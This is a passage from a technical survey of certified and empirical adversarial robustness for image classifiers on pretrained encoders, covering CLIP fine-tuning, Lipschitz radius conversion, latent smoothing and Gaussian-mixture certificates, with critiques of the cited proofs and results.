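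The CIFAR-100 result is weak evidence for or against the theorem. The contrastive loss had a weight of only 0.01 there, compared with 10 on CIFAR-10, and an auto-encoder trained without this loss did equally well under AutoAttack, at 18.5 percent.

A comparison on CIFAR-10 is more favourable to CRoPD. An auto-encoder trained to reconstruct the clean image from an attacked one reached 7.7 percent accuracy under 20-step PGD, against 40.3 for CRoPD. Preventing the features from moving evidently helped more than reconstructing the pixels well. CRoPD also takes less time to train. On CIFAR-100, training the auto-encoder and the head took 8 hours, while adversarially fine-tuning the whole model took 19.6. But fine-tuning worked better where Liu and colleagues tried both. On a two-class version of CIFAR-10, it reached 95.4 percent under PGD, compared with 80.3 for CRoPD with a head trained on clean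 images.

### Training pretrained encoders to keep their features still

The alternative is to change the encoder and then fit ordinary heads to it. *Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training* (Xing, Lin and colleagues, 2024) offers a theory of why such heads can inherit robustness. It assumes that each input mixes a few active features out of many possible ones. After ordinary training of a two-layer network, a hidden unit may respond to several features, so an attacker can use inactive features to disturb it. Adversarial training tends to produce units that respond to one feature each, so the attacker can use only the active ones. A head trained on clean data is then robust too. The proof depends on this model of the data and on the two-layer network, so it explains larger encoders only by analogy.

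Much of the recent work concerns CLIP, a pair of encoders that map images and texts into one feature space. CLIP can classify images without a trained head by comparing an image's features with those of a description of each class. The comparison is linear in the image's features, so the descriptions' features act as the rows of $W$ and both theorems of Nern and colleagues apply.

*Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) describes two ways of fine-tuning the image encoder. TeCoA minimizes the classification loss on attacked images and so needs labels. FARE needs none, because it holds the features of attacked images close to those that the original encoder $g_0$ gives the clean ones:

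$$\min_g\;\mathbb E_x\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\|g(x+\delta)-g_0(x)\|^2\Big].$$

The attacker may choose $\delta=0$, so the clean features also have to stay near their old positions. If the worst distance for an image is $D$, the displacement under the new encoder is at most $2D$ by the triangle inequality. A low FARE loss therefore implies a low AS score if the attacks in training find the worst case.

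Khodabandeh, Afzali and colleagues (2025), in *LORE*, found that FARE loses a lot of clean accuracy at large budgets, especially early in training. Their method adds the constraint

$$\|g(x)-g_0(x)\|^2\le\rho\,\|g_0(x)\|^2,$$

and a small second network learns how strongly to enforce it for each image. They prove that the cosine similarity between an image's features and any fixed vector, such as a class description, then changes by at most $2\sqrt\rho$. For $\rho=0.1$ this is 0.63 on a scale from −1 to 1, which is too loose to protect many predictions, so the case for the constraint rests on the experiments.

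Fine-tuning used ImageNet, and the table gives average accuracy on 13 other datasets. The attack consists of two of AutoAttack's four components.

| CLIP image encoder | No attack | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 54.1 | 39.4 | 26.7 | 9.4 |
| LORE, trained at 2/255 | 57.0 | 42.5 | 29.6 | 10.8 |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 44.7 | 37.2 | 30.1 | 18.2 |
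| LORE, trained at 4/255 | 50.2 | 42.2 | 35.0 | 22.5 |

Fine-tuning gives some robustness to an encoder that had no measurable robustness, but lowers its clean accuracy by 7 to 19 points. These are averages, and results differ widely between tasks. At 4/255, the LORE encoder in the last row classified 56.1 percent of images correctly on STL-10, which has ten broad classes of animals and vehicles, but only 2.8 percent on a dataset of car models. Margins are small when classes differ only in fine details, so a displacement that doesn't affect telling a cat from a truck can be enough to confuse two models of car.

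*Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025) found a similar pattern for encoders fine-tuned on Tiny-ImageNet. Under 10-step PGD at 4/255, none exceeded 5 percent accuracy on a flower dataset or 1 percent on cars and aircraft. According to *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026), part of the cause is that classifying one labelled dataset is very different from CLIP's original training, so fine-tuning on that task weakens the encoder and limits how far its robustness transfers. Attacks can also shift text features, and *Robustness in Both Domains* (Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) adapts adversarial fine-tuning to CLIP's text encoder.

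Attackers may know only the public encoder and not the classifier built on it. Lei, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders*, cite an earlier method, Gen-AF, that raised accuracy under such attacks from 35.6 to 62.3 percent but lowered clean accuracy from 82.0 to 68.7 percent. Their system avoids much of this drop by combining two adversarially fine-tuned encoders with a third trained on clean data, and relying on whichever is more confident.

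The feature loss in that system compares the distances between attacked images with the distances between the same images before the attack, so it doesn't measure paired displacement. In the earlier example with two classes, where the attack swaps their features, these distances stay the same and the feature loss is zero. Lei and colleagues also train on the classification loss of attacked images, and only that loss penalizes the swap.

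All these methods depend on the strength of the attack used to train or test them. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) found that attacks based on cosine similarity alone may fail to fool CLIP when the usual class descriptions are replaced with richer ones, and that encoders fine-tuned on these attacks are less robust. Randomness in the encoder can distort a test's results even more. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) re-examined a classifier built on the frozen features of an image generator, which adds random noise each time it runs. The classifier's reported accuracy under AutoAttack was 46.0 percent, but an attack that averages over the noise reduced it to 17.3 percent.

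A proved limit on feature movement would not have this weakness. *Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026) derives one for a smoothed encoder. It guarantees a minimum cosine similarity between clean and attacked features under any attack of limited Euclidean length.

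## How is a safe radius in feature space turned into one on inputs?

Suppose someone has proved that a head keeps its prediction for every feature vector within a distance $R$ of $g(x)$. If the encoder has Lipschitz constant $L$, the whole network keeps its prediction for every input within $R/L$ of $x$. For any input $x'$ closer than that,

$$\|g(x')-g(x)\|\le L\,\|x'-x\|<R,$$

so $g(x')$ lies in the region where the head's prediction can't change. With $R=0.5$ and $L=5$, the input radius is 0.1.

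Khalid and Paaßen (2026) prove this theorem in *Adversarial Robustness by Combining Prototype Models with Lipschitz Training* and call it "somewhat trivial". Their version needs the Lipschitz inequality only for pairs of points that include $x$, so $L$ can be a constant for $x$ alone, which may be much smaller than the constant for the whole input space.

If $L$ is proved, the theorem limits how far the features can move, which the single-image condition of Nern and colleagues did not do. For their linear heads, $R$ is the normalized margin.

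### Why the converted radius can be too small

Take the encoder $W=\mathrm{diag}(10,1)$, which multiplies the first of two input coordinates by 10 and leaves the second unchanged. The head uses only the second feature, with weight vector $u=(0,1)$, and the sign of the score determines the predicted class. Suppose the score at $x$ is 1. The nearest point in feature space with score 0 is then a distance of 1 away, so $R=1$. The encoder's Lipschitz constant is 10, so the theorem certifies an input radius of 0.1. But changing the first coordinate has no effect on the score, and an attacker has to lower the second by 1 to change the prediction. The exact input radius is therefore 1, ten times the certified one.

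For a linear encoder $W$ and a linear head $u$, Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025), in *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, give the exact radius. A change $\delta$ to the input changes the score by $u\cdot W\delta=(W^\top u)\cdot\delta$. This is at most $\|W^\top u\|\,\|\delta\|$, and an attacker reaches that limit by moving along $W^\top u$. If the score leads by a margin $m$, the exact Euclidean radius is therefore

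$$\frac{m}{\|W^\top u\|}\;\ge\;\frac{m}{\|W\|\,\|u\|}=\frac{R}{L}.$$

The inequality holds because $\|W^\top u\|$ is at most $\|W\|\,\|u\|$, where $\|W\|$ is the encoder's largest stretch. The two-step route thus replaces the slope of the whole network with the product of the steepest slopes of the encoder and the head. In the example, the slope of the whole network is 1 and the product is 10, because the encoder is steepest in a direction that does not affect the head's output. For an invertible linear encoder, the converted radius is too small by a factor of at most the ratio of the encoder's largest stretch to its smallest, which is also 10 here.

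The converted radius is exact if the features are coordinates along orthogonal directions of unit length, because then $\|W^\top u\|=\|u\|$ and $L=1$. Principal component analysis (PCA) produces such features from the directions in which the data vary most.

Steunou and colleagues also use the inequality to argue that sparse PCA, in which each feature depends on only a few pixels, enlarges certified radii. That doesn't follow, since lowering an upper bound on $\|W^\top u\|$ need not lower $\|W^\top u\|$ itself. For Euclidean changes, even the bound doesn't improve, because each row of their sparse $W$ has length 1, which makes $\|W\|$ at least 1, and ordinary PCA already has $\|W\| = 1$. The argument is more plausible for attacks that change every pixel a little. The exact radius is then $m$ divided by the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $W^\top u$, and this sum tends to be smaller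 when most entries are zero. In their experiments on handwritten digits and a two-class CIFAR task, classifiers on sparse features were more robust to attack than classifiers on ordinary PCA features.

Nonlinear encoders have a further source of slack, because $L$ is the encoder's steepest slope over all inputs. The earlier encoder on a line rises from 0 to 1 between 0.4 and 0.6 and is flat elsewhere. At the input 0, with $R=0.5$ and $L=5$, the theorem certifies a radius of 0.1. But the feature stays at 0 until the input reaches 0.4, and it reaches 0.5 only when the input is 0.5, so the true radius is at least 0.5.

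The slack disappears if the score of the whole network has slope exactly 1 between the input and the decision boundary. Brau and colleagues describe two-class networks designed to have this property, called signed distance classifiers. Their score equals the distance to the boundary, so the certified radius equals the length of the shortest successful attack.

### Adding the noise to features instead of pixels

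Randomized smoothing is slow because every noisy copy of an image has to pass through the whole network. Zeng, Su and Huang (2021), in *Certified Defense via Latent Space Randomized Smoothing with Orthogonal Encoders*, run the encoder once, add Gaussian noise to its features, and repeat only the head. The vote gives a latent radius by the usual smoothing formula, and dividing it by the encoder's Lipschitz constant gives an input radius. (Their theorem asks for the Lipschitz property of the head, but this is a slip, since the proof uses it for the encoder.)

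The encoder is designed so that $L=1$, which means dividing the radius by $L$ leaves it unchanged. Its components are orthogonal convolutions, an activation called GroupSort that sorts the numbers within small groups, and skip connections that take a weighted average of a block's input and output.

This encoder does not always preserve the distance between two inputs, although Zeng and colleagues state that it does. GroupSort sends both (1, 2) and (2, 1) to (1, 2), so two points at distance 1.41 end up at distance 0. The skip connections can also map different inputs to the same point. If a block turns $x$ into $-x$ and the skip connection averages the two with equal weights, every input becomes 0.

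The certificate survives, because it needs only that distances never grow. Sorting satisfies this. It leaves the length of a vector unchanged, and the inner product of two vectors is largest when both are in the same order, so

$$\|\mathrm{sort}(a)-\mathrm{sort}(b)\|^2=\|a\|^2+\|b\|^2-2\,\mathrm{sort}(a)\cdot\mathrm{sort}(b)\le\|a-b\|^2 .$$

An encoder that preserved all Euclidean distances would be a linear map plus a constant, so there would be no point in making it deep. Where the encoder shrinks distances, the true input radius can be larger than the latent one, although Zeng and colleagues call the two identical.

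They also argue that restricting $L$ to 1 loses no generality, since any encoder with constant $L$ amounts to multiplying the input by $L$ and then applying an orthogonal network. Rescaling does make no difference, but the network left after factoring out $L$ need not be orthogonal. For example, $\mathrm{diag}(10,1)$ is 10 times $\mathrm{diag}(1,0.1)$, which shrinks the second coordinate to a tenth of its size. That shrinkage causes all the slack in the example whose exact radius is 1.

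The table compares noise on pixels with noise on features for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a WideResNet-34 on ImageNet. The second column shows how much of the network Zeng and colleagues replaced with orthogonal components. They run these components only once per image.

| Data and noise | Part replaced | Average certified radius | Accuracy (%) | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.25 | None, noise on pixels | 0.472 | 80.8 | 11.2 |
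| | 5 of 18 | 0.475 | 79.7 | 10.4 |
| | 9 of 18 | 0.444 | 77.6 | 7.9 |
| | 13 of 18 | 0.387 | 71.3 | 6.1 |
| ImageNet, σ = 0.5 | None, noise on pixels | 1.166 | 71.9 | 87.7 |
| | 16 of 34 | 1.063 | 68.5 | 48.1 |

Replacing about half of the network cuts certification time by 30 percent on CIFAR-10 and 45 percent on ImageNet, but it also reduces the average radius by 6 and 9 percent, respectively. The time saved comes from running fewer layers. It can't come from working in a smaller space, because the CIFAR-10 features contain more than ten times as many numbers as the image.

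Accuracy falls as the encoder gets deeper. Without noise, the CIFAR-10 network correctly classifies 91.3 percent of images with 5 of 18 parts replaced, 86.9 percent with 9 and 79.4 percent with 13. Zeng and colleagues suggest two reasons: deep orthogonal networks are hard to train, partly because they can't use batch normalization, and limiting every layer to slope 1 restricts what the encoder can express.

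Comparing the methods at equal σ is somewhat arbitrary, since the same amount of noise can harm features and pixels to different degrees. At each method's best σ on CIFAR-10, which is 0.5 in every case, the average radius is 0.564 with noise on pixels, 0.561 with 5 of 18 parts replaced, and 0.533 with 9 replaced. Replacing 5 parts then saves about a quarter of the time and reduces the average radius by only 0.003.

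All these radii are Euclidean. On CIFAR-10, where an image has 3,072 values, a radius of 0.444 covers any attack that changes each value by at most 0.008. That is about 2/255, a quarter of the limit usually used to test adversarial training.

### Prototype heads

The same conversion works for other heads with a computable safe radius, including Gaussian mixtures fitted to the features of a pretrained encoder. Khalid and Paaßen's head stores one example point, or prototype, per class in feature space and gives each input the label of the nearest prototype.

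For this head, let $d_1$ be the distance from $g(x)$ to the nearest prototype and $d_2$ the distance to the nearest prototype of another class. Moving the features by $s$ raises $d_1$ by at most $s$ and lowers $d_2$ by at most $s$, so the label cannot change if $s<(d_2-d_1)/2$. If $d_1=1$ and $d_2=1.8$, the latent radius is 0.4, and for an encoder with $L=2$, the input radius is $0.4/2=0.2$.

Researchers often compare prototypes with a deep network's features instead of raw images, because distances between raw images mean little, and this raises accuracy. But *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) points out that the prototype certificate then guarantees nothing about changes to the image unless the encoder's Lipschitz constant is bounded.

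Khalid and Paaßen encourage a constant of 1 with a training penalty. For each training image $x$ they draw one neighbour $y$ by adding Gaussian noise, and they add to the loss

$$\max\big(0,\;\|g(x)-g(y)\|^2-L\,\|x-y\|^2\big)\quad\text{with } L=1.$$

This takes less computation than adversarial training because $y$ doesn't have to be an adversarial example. But it leaves $L$ unproved, since random noise almost never points in the direction where the encoder is steepest. Suppose an encoder for CIFAR-10 images stretches one direction by 10 and discards all the others. Noise spreads its squared length evenly over 3,072 directions, so the squared feature movement is typically about 100/3,072, or 3 percent, of the squared input movement. The penalty is almost always zero, although the true constant is 10.

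The theorem therefore certifies no radius for the networks that Khalid and Paaßen trained. Their evidence for robustness comes from tests with the fast gradient sign method, an attack that takes a single gradient step. Without an attack, all four of their models correctly classified about 98 percent of MNIST images and about 70 percent of images from CIFAR-10 and a ten-class subset of ImageNet. As the attack grew stronger, the prototype head with the penalty kept the highest accuracy on all three datasets. Khalid and Paaßen acknowledge that on CIFAR-10 and the ImageNet subset, changes a person would ignore can still change the predicted label.

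### A service that converts radii for its clients

Some companies host an encoder on their servers and return features for the images that clients send. Clients then train their own classifiers on these features. A client can compute a latent radius for its classifier, but converting it into an input radius requires the encoder's weights, which the company doesn't share. Randomized smoothing on the images doesn't require the weights, but the client has to query the encoder once for every noisy copy.

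Qu, Jia and Gong (2023), in *REaaS*, propose that the service should do the conversion. Certifying an image then takes three steps:

1. The client sends the image and receives its features.
2. The client computes a latent radius $R$ for its classifier, by smoothing or any other method.
3. The client sends the image again together with $R$, and the server returns an input radius.

The server doesn't divide by a global constant. It searches for the largest $r$ such that no change of length $r$ to this particular image can move the features by $R$ or more. It starts with the range from 0 to 10 and halves it until the uncertainty is below 0.001, which takes 14 rounds. In each round, an algorithm called CROWN encloses every feature between two linear functions of the input. This gives a proved limit $a_i$ on how far feature $i$ can move, and the whole feature vector can then move by at most

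$$\sqrt{a_1^2+a_2^2+\dots+a_d^2}.$$

If this is below $R$, then $r$ is safe. The search may miss a larger safe radius, but the one it returns is always valid for the given $R$.

Computing the radius separately for each image can give a much larger result. For the encoder that is flat except between 0.4 and 0.6, a search with tight bounds on how far the feature can move returns a radius of about 0.5 at the input 0, while dividing by $L$ gives 0.1.

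Combining the limits for separate features loses some of this gain. For example, if an encoder leaves an input of 100 numbers unchanged, a change of length $r$ can move any one of them by $r$, so the formula allows a total movement of $10r$, although the true maximum is $r$. The server would then return a tenth of the correct radius. Using the smaller of this limit and $Lr$ would fix that case.

A tighter bound on how far the features move would not fix the example with $\mathrm{diag}(10,1)$, because the features there can move ten times as far as the input. The server therefore returns slightly less than 0.1. The movement is harmless only because the client's classifier ignores the first feature, and the server cannot infer this from $R$, a single number that contains no information about directions.

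Qu and colleagues pretrained small convolutional encoders on Tiny-ImageNet without labels, then trained classifiers on the encoders' features for three other datasets. The table gives the average certified radii under smoothing, each at the best of five noise levels.

| Method and encoder | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise on images, ordinary encoder | 0.157 | 0.226 | 0.134 |
| REaaS, ordinary encoder | 0.020 | 0.011 | 0.015 |
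| REaaS, adversarially pretrained encoder | 0.024 | 0.014 | 0.020 |
| REaaS, encoder trained for small slopes | 0.171 | 0.275 | 0.143 |

REaaS uses two queries per test image instead of 100,000, and about 1 second of server time instead of 73.

But with an ordinary encoder, the conversion gives only a small input radius. The average on CIFAR-10 is 0.020, an eighth of what noise on the images gives with the same type of encoder. REaaS gives a larger average radius than noise on the images only after Qu and colleagues retrain the encoder with a penalty on the product of its layers' Lipschitz constants. Adversarial pretraining hardly helps, since it makes attacks fail without making the slopes easy to bound. Unlike Khalid and Paaßen's penalty, the one in REaaS doesn't have to reach a target for the certificate to be valid, because CROWN bounds the trained network whatever its slopes are.

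The computation CROWN requires grows with the cube of the widest layer's size, and these experiments used images of 32 × 32 pixels. For larger encoders, one alternative is to smooth the encoder itself. *Feature-Space Smoothing* averages an encoder's features over noisy copies of the image and derives a radius within which the cosine similarity between clean and attacked features stays at 0.5 or above.

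A similarity of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, which is large enough to change the label with many heads. For example, if two class vectors have equal lengths and are at right angles, and an image's features point exactly along one of them, the decision boundary is only 45 degrees away. Certifying the label would then require a similarity above 0.71, which holds only within a smaller input radius. This route also requires many runs of the encoder, which latent smoothing avoids.

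### Attackers who change the features directly

In split computing, an attacker can intercept the features between phone and server and change them directly, so the latent radius $R$ applies without conversion. If the attacker can change the image by up to $r$ and then the features by up to $s$, the prediction is safe when $Lr+s<R$.

*Adversarial Attacks to Latent Representations of Distributed Neural Networks in Split Computing* measures how well attacks on latent representations work, but does not certify robustness to them. It tests six architectures: VGG16, ResNet-50 and ResNet-152, each with and without a narrow layer that compresses the features before transmission. It runs ten attacks, four of which use gradients, on 1,000 ImageNet images that the networks classify correctly.

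With equal numerical budgets, all ten attacks on the compressed ResNet-152 succeeded more often when they perturbed pixels than when they perturbed features. The next table shows the percentage of images on which PGD succeeded, depending on where the attacker intervenes. Both networks have five blocks of layers.

| Network and budget | Pixels | After block 1 | After block 3 | After block 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
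| VGG16, 0.003 | 98.8 | 50.3 | 22.3 | 6.5 |
| VGG16, 0.015 | 99.9 | 98.5 | 93.5 | 35.2 |
| ResNet-152, 0.003 | 88.1 | 65.5 | 43.1 | 1.6 |
| ResNet-152, 0.015 | 99.4 | 99.1 | 98.5 | 7.3 |

The study explains this pattern with a theorem about mutual information. Write $Y$ for the label, $X$ for the image and $T$ for its features. The theorem defines distortion as the information about the label that the image contains and the features lack, $I(X;Y)-I(T;Y)$. Now compare an attack on the image, which produces $X'$ with features $T'$, with an attack on the features, which produces $T''$. If both cause the same distortion $D$, then

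$$I(T';Y)=I(X';Y)-D\;\le\;I(X;Y)-D=I(T'';Y).$$

The inequality holds because the attacked image can't contain more information about the label than the clean one, assuming that the attacker gets the label only from the image. Features therefore keep at least as much information about the label when the attacker changes them directly as when the attacker changes the image. This result depends almost entirely on the condition of equal distortion, which the experiments don't enforce. They give each attack the same numerical budget, which can cause very different distortions at different layers.

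The effect of a given budget also depends on the scale of the features, so the low success rates after block 5 may partly reflect large feature values. A fairer comparison would set each layer's budget relative to the typical size of its features.

A test on a small MNIST network comes closer to testing the theorem, because it estimates the information directly. With a budget of 0.05, accuracy was 78.6 percent when PGD changed the pixels and 88.6 percent when it changed the features after the second convolutional layer. All five estimators gave higher estimates of the remaining information after the feature attack. But their estimates for the pixel attack ranged from 1.0 to 22.0, and a label with ten equally common values can't carry more than 2.3 nats, so only the ordering is informative.

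Some of the apparent robustness is due to weak attacks. After block 3 of ResNet-152, with a budget of 0.015, PGD succeeded on 98.5 percent of images, but Square Attack succeeded on only 21.9 percent. The study attributes the poor results of Square Attack and two similar methods to searching only part of the feature space.

Attacks on the features succeeded less often when a layer compressed the features to 12 channels, which lowered accuracy from the original ResNet-152's 78.3 percent to 77.5 percent. Compressing them to 3 channels lowered accuracy to 70.0 percent and generally made the attacks more successful than with 12 channels.

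A network that resists small changes to its features doesn't necessarily resist small changes to pixels. With a budget of 0.003, PGD fooled VGG16 on 6.5 percent of images by changing the last block's features and on 98.8 percent by changing pixels. Small pixel changes can grow as they pass through the layers, so a pixel attacker isn't limited to feature changes of 0.003. Only a limit on that growth, such as $L$, could turn resistance to feature changes into resistance to pixel changes.

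### Noise in an image generator's code

A concept bottleneck model first predicts attributes that people can name, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then derives the label from them. In *Interpretable but Fragile?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) use latent smoothing to test whether this makes a classifier more robust. Their latent space is the code space of an image generator $G$. They add Gaussian noise to a code $z$, generate an image from each noisy code, and take the label the classifier predicts most often. The smoothing formula then gives a safe radius for changes to $z$.

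The concept layer didn't improve the certificates on generated pictures of birds with noise of σ = 0.10. An ordinary ResNet-50 had an average certified radius of 0.103, compared with 0.092 for its concept-based counterpart. The smoothed predictions agreed with the original label for 81.7 percent of images with the ordinary model and 77.2 percent with the concept-based one. These figures measure stability rather than correctness, because the test used only images on which the two unsmoothed models agreed.

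On RIVAL-10, a dataset with ten broad classes, both models had a radius of 0.246 and kept every label. With 1,000 noisy samples per image and the study's confidence bounds, no radius at this noise level can exceed about 0.251. Both models are close to that limit, so this comparison can't show whether one is more robust than the other.

Zhang and colleagues also smoothed the concepts by flipping each attribute at random before the generator draws the image. With a flip probability of 0.2, the certificates on RIVAL-10 covered about three flipped attributes out of 18 for both models. On the bird images, they covered fewer than 0.01 on average. Under a strong gradient attack on the whole pipeline, the concept-based model did better than the ordinary one against changes to the code but worse against changes to the concepts.

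These radii can't be converted into pixel radii by dividing by a Lipschitz constant. The generator maps codes to images, so its constant $L_G$ guarantees only that codes within $R$ of $z$ produce images within $L_GR$ of $G(z)$. Any ball around $G(z)$, however small, may still contain images that no certified code produces, and a typical pixel attack produces an image that no code generates. Zhang and colleagues therefore state that their results don't replace tests in pixel space. In the CIFAR-10 measurements by Fawzi and colleagues, the highest radius was about four times as large when perturbed images had to come from the generator as when they didn't.

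## Can a statistical model fitted to the features supply a certificate?

Latent smoothing runs the head many times to find a safe radius in feature space. With a prototype head, a formula is enough. Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*, derive such a formula for a head that models the features of each class as a Gaussian, the bell curve in many dimensions. Their system, GENELLIPS, takes five steps:

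1. Add a few layers to a frozen pretrained encoder and train them so that the features of each class look Gaussian.
2. Fit a mean and a covariance matrix to the features of each class.
3. Give an image the class that is most probable under the fitted Gaussians.
4. Compute a latent radius from the winning class's lead.
5. Divide it by an estimate of the encoder's Lipschitz constant near the image.

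The latent radius in step 4 is proved whether or not the features are Gaussian, but the input radius in step 5 depends on an estimate. A separate theorem predicts how many images the head will certify, and only that prediction depends on how well the Gaussians fit the features.

### Why the shape of the data matters

The idea comes from work on when a robust classifier can exist. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, prove that one can exist only if the data occupy very little of the input space. Suppose inputs lie in a ball of radius 1 in $n$ dimensions, and a classifier has adversarial risk at most $\delta$ for Euclidean changes up to $\varepsilon$. Then at least one class has a share $1-\delta$ of its probability in a set of volume at most $Ce^{-n\varepsilon}$, where $C$ is the volume of the region in which the classifier predicts that class.

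An input is safe only if it lies inside the region with its label and more than $\varepsilon$ from the boundary, but in high dimensions almost all of a region's volume is near its boundary. For example, shrinking the radius of a 100-dimensional ball by a tenth leaves only $0.9^{100}$, or about 0.003 percent, of its volume.

Several classes could occupy the same small region, so small volume isn't sufficient, and Pal and colleagues add a separation condition. Let $S_k$ be a region that contains at least $1-\delta$ of class $k$, and suppose that at most a share $\gamma$ of each class falls within $2\varepsilon$ of any other class's region. Then a classifier that predicts $k$ everywhere within $\varepsilon$ of $S_k$, except where these expanded regions overlap, has an adversarial risk of at most $\delta+\gamma$.

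In *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization*, Pal, Vidal and Sulam (2024) extend this result to any measure of distance and call the property localization. They point out that people can still recognize ImageNet photographs after changes to a few pixels, so the photographs must be localized, but the values of $C$, $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are unknown. Neither paper gives a general method for finding the regions $S_k$ in real data.

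If each class is Gaussian, the regions are ellipsoids around the class means, and standard formulas give the share of a class inside each one. For example, two equally common Gaussian classes might lie on a line, with means 6 apart, standard deviation 1 and an attack budget of 1. If $S_k$ is everything within 2 of the mean, then $\delta$ is 4.6 percent and $\gamma$ is 2.3 percent, which guarantees 93.2 percent accuracy under attack. A classifier with its threshold halfway between the means achieves 97.7 percent under the same attack. Emmanouilidis and colleagues also replace the total $\delta+\gamma$ with a certificate for each point, which can be much tighter. In their experiments on synthetic Gaussian data, these pointwise certificates gave higher certified accuracy than $1-\delta-\gamma$.

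### The latent radius

Let $\mu_i$, $\Sigma_i$ and $\pi_i$ be the mean, the covariance matrix and the share of class $i$. The head gives a feature vector $z$ the score

$$s_i(z)=-(z-\mu_i)^\top\Sigma_i^{-1}(z-\mu_i)-\log\det\Sigma_i+2\log\pi_i .$$

The first term is the squared distance to the class mean, measured in units of the class's spread. The other terms lower the scores of widely spread classes and raise those of common ones. Choosing the class with the highest score is an old method called quadratic discriminant analysis.

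Suppose class $y$ wins at $z$. If an attacker moves the features by $v$, the lead of $y$ over a rival $j$ changes by exactly

$$-2\,v\cdot a_j+v^\top\big(\Sigma_j^{-1}-\Sigma_y^{-1}\big)v,\qquad a_j=\Sigma_y^{-1}(z-\mu_y)-\Sigma_j^{-1}(z-\mu_j).$$

Let $m$ be the lead over the runner-up and $c$ the length of the longest $a_j$. Let $\lambda$ be the smallest eigenvalue of the matrices $\Sigma_j^{-1}-\Sigma_y^{-1}$ over all rivals, and set $\kappa=\max(-\lambda,0)$. The lead over every rival is then at least $m-2c\|v\|-\kappa\|v\|^2$. This stays positive as long as $\|v\|$ is below

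$$R=\frac{m}{c+\sqrt{c^2+\kappa m}} .$$

For example, let class A have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and class B have mean 4 and standard deviation 2, with both equally common. At the feature 0, the score is 0 for A and −5.39 for B, so $m=5.39$. With $c=1$ and $\kappa=0.75$, this gives $R=1.66$. The radius is exact here, since the prediction changes to B at 1.66. Leaving out the curvature term $\kappa$ would give 2.69, which is too large.

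With many classes, the radius can be smaller than necessary because $m$, $c$ and $\kappa$ may come from three different rival classes. Computing a radius for each rival class separately and taking the smallest is also valid, never gives a smaller result, and takes very little computation.

This derivation uses only the algebra of quadratic functions, so it holds whether or not the features are Gaussian. If the features of a class formed a ring around an empty centre, for example, a Gaussian would be a poor model and the classifier might make many mistakes, but the derivation would still hold. In their theorem, Emmanouilidis and colleagues state the radius only for a perfect fit, which is an unnecessary restriction.

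The fitted means and covariances don't have to be accurate either, because the certificate is about the classifier that uses them. Emmanouilidis and colleagues do prove that the fitted radius approaches the one for the true Gaussians as the number of images grows. Their proof gives an error of order $(d/n)^{1/4}$ for $d$ features and $n$ images per class. Ignoring constants, an error of 0.1 with 128 features would take about 1.3 million images per class, while CIFAR-10 has 5,000 for training. (The theorem as printed asks for far fewer images than its proof supports.)

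### What the fit predicts

The fit matters for a result about the whole population. Let $P$ be the true distribution of features and $Q$ the fitted mixture, with $KL(P\,\|\,Q)\le\varepsilon$. (In this result $\varepsilon$ measures the misfit, not the size of an attack.) Let $\mathcal C$ be the set of feature vectors that the head certifies. Pinsker's inequality limits the total variation between $P$ and $Q$ to $\sqrt{\varepsilon/2}$, and total variation limits the difference in the probability of any event. Therefore

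$$P(\mathcal C)\ge Q(\mathcal C)-TV(P,Q)\ge Q(\mathcal C)-\sqrt{\varepsilon/2}.$$

Emmanouilidis and colleagues conclude that certified accuracy falls by at most $\sqrt{\varepsilon/2}$ when the features are only approximately Gaussian, where $\varepsilon$ is their divergence from a Gaussian. A divergence of 0.02 lowers certified accuracy by up to 10 percentage points. At $\varepsilon=2$ the bound is uninformative because it allows a loss of 100 points.

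A divergence of 0.02 is very small for 128 features. If the features are independent, their divergences add up, so a divergence of only 0.01 in each feature gives $\varepsilon=1.28$, which allows a loss of 80 points.

The paper doesn't measure $\varepsilon$ for its encoders. It supports the fit with Mardia's test, which checks whether a sample's skewness (asymmetry) and kurtosis (tail weight) match those of a Gaussian. All classes of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet passed. But a distribution can match a Gaussian in both respects and still have an infinite KL divergence from it. One example is a variable that equals 0 with probability 2/3 and $\sqrt3$ or $-\sqrt3$ with probability 1/6 each. It has the same mean, variance, skewness and kurtosis as a standard normal variable, but the divergence is infinite because it takes only three values.

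Digital images have the same problem. There are finitely many images of any given size, so their features take finitely many values, and a Gaussian mixture gives that set of values probability 0. Strictly speaking, $\varepsilon$ is therefore infinite for any encoder. Treating pixel values as continuous avoids this but still requires estimating a divergence in 128 dimensions.

The theorem also doesn't cover everything that certified accuracy usually measures. The set $\mathcal C$ contains certified features whether or not their predicted label is correct, so $P(\mathcal C)$ is the share of images that the head certifies. To include correctness, the divergence would have to compare the joint distributions of features and labels. A radius in pixels also depends on the encoder's slope near each image. Two images with the same features can have different slopes, so "certified at an input radius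 of 0.5" isn't an event in feature space unless a single constant bounds the slope for all images.

A simpler way to estimate $P(\mathcal C)$ is to count the certified images in a test set. Test images are draws from the true distribution, so the certified share of 10,000 of them is within about 1.4 percentage points of the population's share with 95 percent confidence. The KL bound would need an $\varepsilon$ below 0.0004 to be as accurate.

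### Estimating the encoder's slope

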